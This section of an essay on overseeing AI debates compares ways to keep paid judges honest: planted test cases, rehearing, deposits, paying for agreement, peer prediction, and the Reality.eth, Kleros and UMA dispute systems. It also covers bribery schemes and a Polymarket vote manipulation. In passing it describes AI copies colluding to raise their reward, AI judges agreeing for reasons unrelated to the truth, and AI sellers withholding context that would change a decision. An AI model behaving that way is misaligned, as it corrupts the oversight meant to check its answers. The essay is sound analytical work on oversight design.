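The judge in the running example charges $50, spends $30 on careful work and has future work worth $1,980. Clients recognise one bad verdict in twenty, so a bad verdict costs her $99 on average, and any larger bribe corrupts her. Clients can raise this limit by catching more bad verdicts or giving her more to lose. Some schemes replace the fixed fee with pay that depends on how judges vote, and others try to leave the judge less to decide.

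### Planted cases

The client mixes cases with known answers into the judge's work, unmarked, and stops hiring judges who get them wrong. This works best against carelessness. Suppose a judge who skips the reading saves $30 and still guesses right 90% of the time. If a share s of her cases are planted and the client notices every mistake on those, careful reading pays when

0.1 × (s + 0.05(1 − s)) × $1,980 ≥ $30.

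That requires s to be about 11%. The client pays $50 for each planted verdict, which adds about $6 to the cost of each real one. Raising the fee enough to get the same care would add about $41.

Planted cases do much less against bribery, because nobody offers a bribe on them. A judge can read everything, pass every test and still sell one real verdict. To catch her, the client would have to plant bribes as well. If one offer in five came from the client, a judge who accepted an offer would have a 24% chance of being exposed, and the limit would rise to about $475. The fake offers would have to be convincing, and honest judges might resent them.

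Planted cases take longer to expose a judge who guesses because honest judges also make mistakes. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges were right 84% of the time when people debated, so a client can't dismiss a judge for one wrong answer. To tell such a judge from one who guesses and is right 70% of the time, a client needs nearly 30 planted cases among more than 250 cases in all.

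Someone also has to know the answers to the test cases in advance. A developer can use old questions that events have since settled, or add a flaw to a working program. But these cases may be easier than the ones the developer needs judged, or look different from them. A judge who can recognize the tests will read only those and guess on the rest.

### Hearing a case twice

A client who doesn't know any answers can send a random sample of cases to a second judge. If the second judge rehears a fifth of the cases and is right 84% of the time, the chance of catching a bad verdict rises from 5% to 21%. A fifth is the share of readings that colleges repeated in Gujarat.

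But the second judge will also wrongly contradict about 3% of honest verdicts. If the client drops a judge after a single contradiction, even an honest judge can't expect to last long, and her future work is worth only about $475. A bribe of $84 is then enough to corrupt her, so the extra checks have made her cheaper to bribe.

The client can avoid this by reviewing the case after a contradiction. Suppose two more judges then hear it, and the first judge loses her work only if both also disagree with her. An honest judge's risk of losing her work is now less than one in a thousand per case, and the limit on bribes rises to about $296. The extra hearings cost the client about $13 per case. These figures assume that the judges make mistakes independently, which may not be true of judges who read the same transcript.

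The second judge also works for a fixed fee, so she needs checking too. If she can see the first verdict, it is easiest for her to agree with it. The client should hide it from her and choose her only after the first judge has ruled, so that a briber can't approach both at the start. Planted cases can test whether she reads them. A third layer of judges would have the same problem. Rehearing alone shows only how often judges agree, so the chain has to end with something the client can trust without another judge, such as a measurement, an event that settles the question, or a person who needs the true answer for her own use, like Judy in Christiano's wagers.

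### A deposit the judge can lose

A judge can also hand over a deposit F, which she forfeits if the client catches her giving a bad verdict. The honesty condition becomes

g ≤ p(V + F).

With V = $1,980 and p = 0.05, a deposit of $5,000 raises the limit from $99 to $349. If she hears a hundred cases a year and could earn 5% on the money elsewhere, the deposit costs her $2.50 per case. Raising her fee enough to reach the same limit would cost the client about $50 per case. A deposit also works on her last case before retirement, when she has no future work to lose. At p = 0.05, the $5,000 still makes her refuse anything up to $250, as long as the client holds it until a wrong verdict has had time to come to light.

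The deposit can't make up for a low chance of detection when the stakes are high. It would have to be about $198,000 to make her refuse $10,000 at p = 0.05. Honest judges would also lose their deposits when clients wrongly condemn their verdicts. If clients wrongly condemn 2% of honest verdicts, a $5,000 deposit costs an honest judge $100 per case on average, twice her fee, and she won't take the work. Even a $1,000 deposit would wipe out her $20 profit.

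Deposits therefore work better with a careful procedure for deciding who was wrong. Under the rule that three later judges must all disagree with her, the same $5,000 deposit raises the limit to about $1,000, ten times the original. The forfeited money shouldn't go to anyone who can influence that decision, or losing parties will have a reason to complain about every verdict.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, work out how large deposits should be in prediction markets where voters decide who won each bet. Each voter puts up a deposit, called a stake, and votes count in proportion to stakes. To make an attacker risk at least as much as he can win, the stakes behind the vote must total at least π/α, where π is his gain from a false result and α is the share of votes he needs. For a gain of $1 million and a simple majority, the total is $2 million.

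One stake can back several markets, so a voter with $100,000 might use it to corrupt ten markets worth $100,000 each and lose it only once. Liu and colleagues therefore assign each voter a share of every market's stake requirement and don't let her total exceed her stake. They also pay voters for checking. In their simulations with data from Polymarket, a large prediction market, 99% of the markets that met the stake requirement needed rewards of no more than about $120 each under their baseline cost assumptions.

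Their guarantee depends on a higher authority that reviews disputed votes. They assume somebody reports every manipulated result and this authority always identifies it correctly, so p = 1. If only one manipulation in four led to a penalty, the stakes would have to be four times as large. They also assume every voter has done the checking, so the guarantee covers corruption but not carelessness.

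### Paying jurors to agree

If nobody can find out which verdicts were right, a client might pay judges for agreeing with each other. *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors*, by Ioannis Caragiannis and Nikolaj Schwartzbach, analyses such payments for jurors who care only about pay and effort.

Each juror decides how much effort to put into studying a case. With no effort, she has a 50% chance of forming the right opinion. Effort raises that chance if she is well-informed and lowers it if she is misinformed, but she doesn't know which she is. In the paper's main example, a well-informed juror who puts in effort x forms the right opinion with probability 1 − e^(−x)/2.

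Let Q be how much more a juror expects to earn by voting for the right answer than for the wrong one. If she earns the same however she votes, Q is zero. Effort then adds nothing to her pay, so she makes none and votes at random. If only jurors who vote with the majority are paid, and the majority is usually right, Q is positive. The first bit of effort raises her expected pay by Q/2 per unit. She makes that effort only if it earns her more than 1 per unit, so she studies the case only if Q is more than 2.

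Suppose each of 100 jurors earns 3 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. A juror who expects the majority to be right will work until her own chance of being right is two-thirds. The majority of 100 such jurors is still right more than 99.9% of the time.

A small jury is much less reliable. With three jurors, each finds it hard to predict what the other two will say, and by the same formulas the reward would have to be 9 to get the same effort from them. Their majority would then be right only 74% of the time. This remedy would therefore be weaker in an AI debate with only a few judges.

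A deeper problem is that voting for the wrong answer can also be stable. Suppose every juror studies the case and then votes against her own opinion. The majority is usually wrong, but anyone who votes with it still gets paid, so no juror gains by switching. Caragiannis and Schwartzbach prove that for every stable pattern of voting that tends to find the truth, there is an opposite pattern, also stable, that tends to miss it by the same margin. A pattern in which no juror makes any effort is also always stable.

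They argue that jurors will usually end up in the good pattern if several assumptions hold. Jurors must start by making some effort and voting honestly, and more effort must bring them closer to the truth on average. They must not talk to each other, and they must learn from past cases whether their opinions tend to match everyone else's. A misinformed juror who sees that she keeps disagreeing with the majority can then help by voting against her own opinion.

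Paying jurors for agreement strengthens whatever tendency they already have. In simulations with 100 jurors, where well-informed jurors initially had an 82% chance of reading a case correctly, rewards of 2.5 or less gave mostly random verdicts. With larger rewards, the jury became very reliable if enough jurors were well-informed, and reliably wrong if too few were. When the jurors made little effort at the start, the verdicts stayed mostly random. Paying for agreement is therefore dangerous in disputes where most people share a misconception. Debate often failed to correct such misconceptions in the experiments by Carro and colleagues.

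Caragiannis and Schwartzbach compare their approach with peer prediction, a family of payment rules that also don't require the correct answer but aim to make honest reporting each person's best choice. One such rule pays a judge for matching another judge's verdict, and pays more when that verdict is rarer.

Suppose the earlier judge, who reads cases correctly 70% of the time, studies an AI answer that everyone thinks is 80% likely to be right, and it seems wrong to her. There is still a 55% chance that another honest judge would say "right", so a flat $40 for matching that judge gives her a reason to say "right" too. The payment can instead be higher for matching on the less likely report. Before anyone reads the case, an honest judge has a 38% chance of saying "wrong". If matching on "wrong" pays $53 and matching on "right" pays $32, she expects about $24 for saying "wrong" and $18 for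 saying "right". If the answer had seemed right to her, she would also do better by reporting that, with an expected $21 against $18.

To set those amounts, the client must know how often honest judges would give each verdict. The payments also give judges a reason to coordinate, because if they all say "wrong" every time, each collects $53 without reading anything. Model judges wouldn't need to conspire, because copies of one model agree with each other for reasons unrelated to the truth.

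### Reality.eth: betting until somebody calls the judge

Reality.eth uses a paid judge only as a last resort. According to its *White paper*, a questioner posts a question with a reward, a time limit and the name of an arbitrator (the judge). Anyone can then answer by putting up a bond, a deposit that backs the answer. Anyone else can give a different answer, or the same one again, with a bond at least twice as large. Each new answer restarts the time limit, and the latest answer becomes final when the time runs out.

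In the paper's worked example, the reward is 100 and the right answer is A. Alice answers A with a bond of 1, Bob answers B with 2, Alice repeats A with 4, and Bob repeats B with 8. Charlie then answers A with 16, Dave answers B with 32, and Charlie ends the contest by repeating A with 64. Bob loses 10 and Dave loses 32. Charlie gets his bonds back and makes 136, including the reward, after paying Alice 4 for giving the answer before him. Alice makes 6. Later versions also take 2.5% of most reclaimed bonds.

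At any point before the end, someone can pay the arbitrator to decide. This is worthwhile once the bond at stake exceeds the fee. If bonds start at $1 and the arbitrator charges $500, that happens at the tenth answer. When the arbitrator overturns the latest answer, the winnings go to whoever paid for the ruling. Reality.eth's *Arbitrators* explains that if the winnings went to the person who first gave the right answer, a liar could give that answer under another name and collect his own lost bond.

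Unlike Knuteson's original protocol, the scheme gives strangers a reason to contest a false answer. An honest answerer should be willing to keep raising the bond as long as she trusts the arbitrator, and most questions should never reach arbitration.

Reality.eth's documentation states that nobody can rely on the system's answers if the arbitrator is untrustworthy. A corrupt arbitrator could confirm a false answer and give the liar the bonds posted by honest answerers. The arbitrator earns the same fee whichever side they pick. The better the system works, the fewer disputes they hear and the less future work they stand to lose.

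One partial remedy is the question fee listed in Reality.eth's *Fees and payments*. The arbitrator can charge it on every question that names him, including those nobody disputes. If he charged 50 cents on each of 10,000 questions a year, that would earn him $5,000 a year for very little work. At a discount rate of 5%, that income is worth about $100,000, and he would lose it if questioners stopped naming him.

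Bonds also fail when no one contests a false answer before it becomes final, and an attacker could hide one among many correctly answered questions. If a question is vague, people may hesitate to correct even an obviously wrong answer because they can't tell which other answer will win. For AI oversight, the main difficulty is that some onlooker must know the answer well enough to bet on it.

### Kleros: larger juries on appeal

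One of the arbitrators that Reality.eth suggests is Kleros, a blockchain court that combines deposits, payment for agreement and appeals. *Kleros* (Lesaege, Ast and George, 2019) builds on an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. He asked people where in New York they would meet a stranger if they hadn't arranged a place, and most chose the information booth at Grand Central Terminal. Kleros relies on the truth being a similar meeting point, which each juror picks because she expects the others to pick it.

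In the paper's example, a client in France refuses to pay a programmer in Guatemala for a website. People who want to serve as jurors put up tokens, and Kleros draws three of them at random to decide the dispute, with better odds for those who staked more. They vote in secret and reveal their votes later, so that they can't copy each other. Jurors who disagree with the final ruling get no fee and lose part of their stake to those who agree with it.

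The loser can appeal to a jury with twice as many members plus one, so juries grow from 3 to 7, 15 and 31. To get a majority, a briber must bribe 2 jurors, then 4, 8 and 16. The final appeal decides who gets paid at every level, so a juror bribed in the first round still loses money if a later jury reverses her decision.

The victim must pay for these juries too, at least until she wins. If jurors earn $20 each, the first appeal costs $140, the second $300 and the third $620. Someone with a few hundred dollars at stake may stop after the first appeal. Lesaege and colleagues suggest that insurers could cover the deposits in exchange for a share of the winnings, but an insurer would have to be able to tell who deserves to win.

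Paying for agreement also allows an unusually cheap bribe, known as a p + epsilon attack. Suppose a juror gains $20 for voting with the final ruling and loses $30 for voting against it. A briber promises $51 to anyone who votes for the false side if that side loses. The juror now does better by voting falsely, whatever the others do. A false vote earns her $20 if the false side wins and $21 if it loses, while an honest vote loses her $30 or earns her $20. If every juror reasons this way, the false side wins and the briber pays nothing. The offer still works if jurors expect an honest jury to overturn them on appeal, because the briber has promised to cover that loss. But they have to believe him, and he has to be ready to pay a great deal if a later jury resists.

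### Polymarket and the voters who bet

Polymarket relies on a similar system called UMA. Anyone can propose the outcome of a market by putting up a bond, and the outcome stands if nobody objects. People have between two hours and two days to object, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). Disputes can go to a vote of UMA token holders, weighted by their holdings, and voters in the minority pay a penalty. Disputes are rare. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) counted 1,604 disputes for 159,447 proposals, or about 1%.

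In March 2025, Polymarket users had traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. No deal had been reached when somebody proposed "yes" as the outcome. Others objected, but the vote still went to "yes". CoinDesk (2025) reports that the market's probability of "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, that the bond for proposing an outcome was $750, and that many users suspected a large token holder. Polymarket acknowledged that users had not expected the result but refused refunds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

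Someone who bought $9,000 of "yes" at 9% would have received $100,000. Penalizing minority votes doesn't deter a voter with enough tokens to create the majority, and it then punishes the voters who were right. In late 2025, *SoK* (2025), a survey of such markets, found that five accounts controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and thirteen controlled more than 65%, enough to pass a result.

UMA's designers expect a false result to lower the value of the voters' tokens. Liu and colleagues object that this loss is unrelated to what an attacker can win on a particular market and doesn't compensate the victims.

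Conflicts of interest are common. A Wall Street Journal analysis, republished as Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, linked at least 60% of the UMA voters active over the past year to Polymarket accounts. In nearly one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. A spokesman for the foundation behind UMA said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from traders who had lost. He has a point about some of the complaints. When Polymarket users bet on whether President Zelenskyy would wear a suit, the market first settled on "yes" and then, after a dispute, on "no". The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports accusations of manipulation both times.

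One voter, who calls himself Scout, admitted to the Journal that he often bet on disputes he was voting on. He argued that voters with no money at stake spent "five minutes max" on research, and that the choice was between "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest". He was defending his own conduct, but a bet does give a voter a reason to study the dispute as well as to lie about it.

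### Asking less of the judge

Another approach is to leave the judge less to decide. In Knuteson's variant with a test agreed beforehand, the judge only has to run the test and report the result. But it can be hard to agree on everything in advance. Nechepurenko found 1,549 official clarifications to the rules of Polymarket's markets, most of which came after the market had requested an outcome but before anyone had proposed one.

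*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, by Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir and Long Tran-Thanh, keeps a human evaluator but gives AI systems a reason to tell her whatever she would need to know. The paper starts from a flaw in simpler schemes, where the evaluator looks at a piece of information and pays what it seems to be worth. Suppose she thinks an event has a 10% chance. One fact raises her estimate to 40%, and a second, which puts the first in context, lowers it to 20%. By the logarithmic score from the debate experiments, the first fact alone seems to improve her expected score by 0.45, and both together by only 0.06, so a seller who knows both will mention only the first.

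In their market, the buyer's AI agent can check each offer by buying further information, down to a fixed depth, but it has to remember what it learns while checking. For instance, it might learn that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy, and then, while deciding which of these facts to buy, that boiling makes legumes safe. If it forgets the last fact, it will recommend rice when boiled legumes would have been better. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no other procedure limited to the information available at each step gives the buyer a better expected result, as judged before she knows what sellers will offer.

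For training, they propose a different rule, in which copies of a model take turns adding information until the next copy expects to gain nothing by speaking. The evaluator then uses everything she has learned to estimate how much each contribution improved her decision, and rewards the copy that made it. A misleading first statement should earn little, because a later copy can earn a reward by exposing it. Under their assumptions, the first copy gives the most useful-looking statement that survives this process, and the others stay silent. The number of turns has to be open-ended, because a fixed group of copies could collude to raise their total reward.

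The paper gives an example where this fails. Option 1 is right, and a cheap fact supports it. A second cheap fact seems to refute the first. A third fact answers the refutation but costs 100 to produce, far more than the right decision is worth. The first copy expects to lose the argument, so it never mentions the truth. The paper doesn't yet prove the hoped-for result that the harm can't exceed the cost of defending the right answer.

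They have built a working server for the market, but their arguments for both schemes are theoretical. They also assume that the evaluator weighs everything correctly and reports her honest estimate. A hired evaluator might skip the reading or take a bribe to misreport her estimate.

### What each remedy needs someone to know

The remedies differ most in the knowledge they require, and in many AI disputes that knowledge is what the client lacks.

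| Remedy | Honesty pays when | What someone has to know | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted cases | The expected loss from failing a test exceeds the cost of reading | The answers to some cases in advance | The judge spots the tests, or sells only real verdicts |
| Random re-judging | g ≤ pV, with a higher p | Who is right when two judges disagree | The judges share the same mistakes |
| Judge's deposit | g ≤ p(V + F) | Which verdicts were bad, with very few false alarms | Honest judges refuse the work |
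| Pay for matching the majority | The extra pay for voting with a truthful majority exceeds the cost of effort | That effort brings most jurors closer to the truth | Jurors settle on a wrong answer |
| Peer prediction | Other judges report honestly and rarer matches pay more | How often honest judges give each verdict | All the judges give the best-paid verdict |
| Doubling bonds (Reality.eth) | The arbitrator is likely to rule for the truth | The answer, for at least one onlooker and the arbitrator | Nobody is watching, or the arbitrator is corrupt |
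| Appeals to larger juries (Kleros) | Buying every jury costs more than the verdict is worth | That the first ruling was wrong, for the loser and a later jury | The loser can't afford to appeal |
| Token-holder vote (UMA) | Voters would lose more on their tokens than they could win on the bet | The answer, for most of the voting power | A few large holders have bet on the outcome |
| Test agreed beforehand | g ≤ p(V + F), with a client who loses by any false ruling | How to test an answer before seeing it | The test is too expensive or measures the wrong thing |
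| Recursive inspection | Defending the truth costs less than it earns | The relevant facts, for the AI systems, and how to weigh them, for the evaluator | A cheap objection keeps an expensive truth from coming out |
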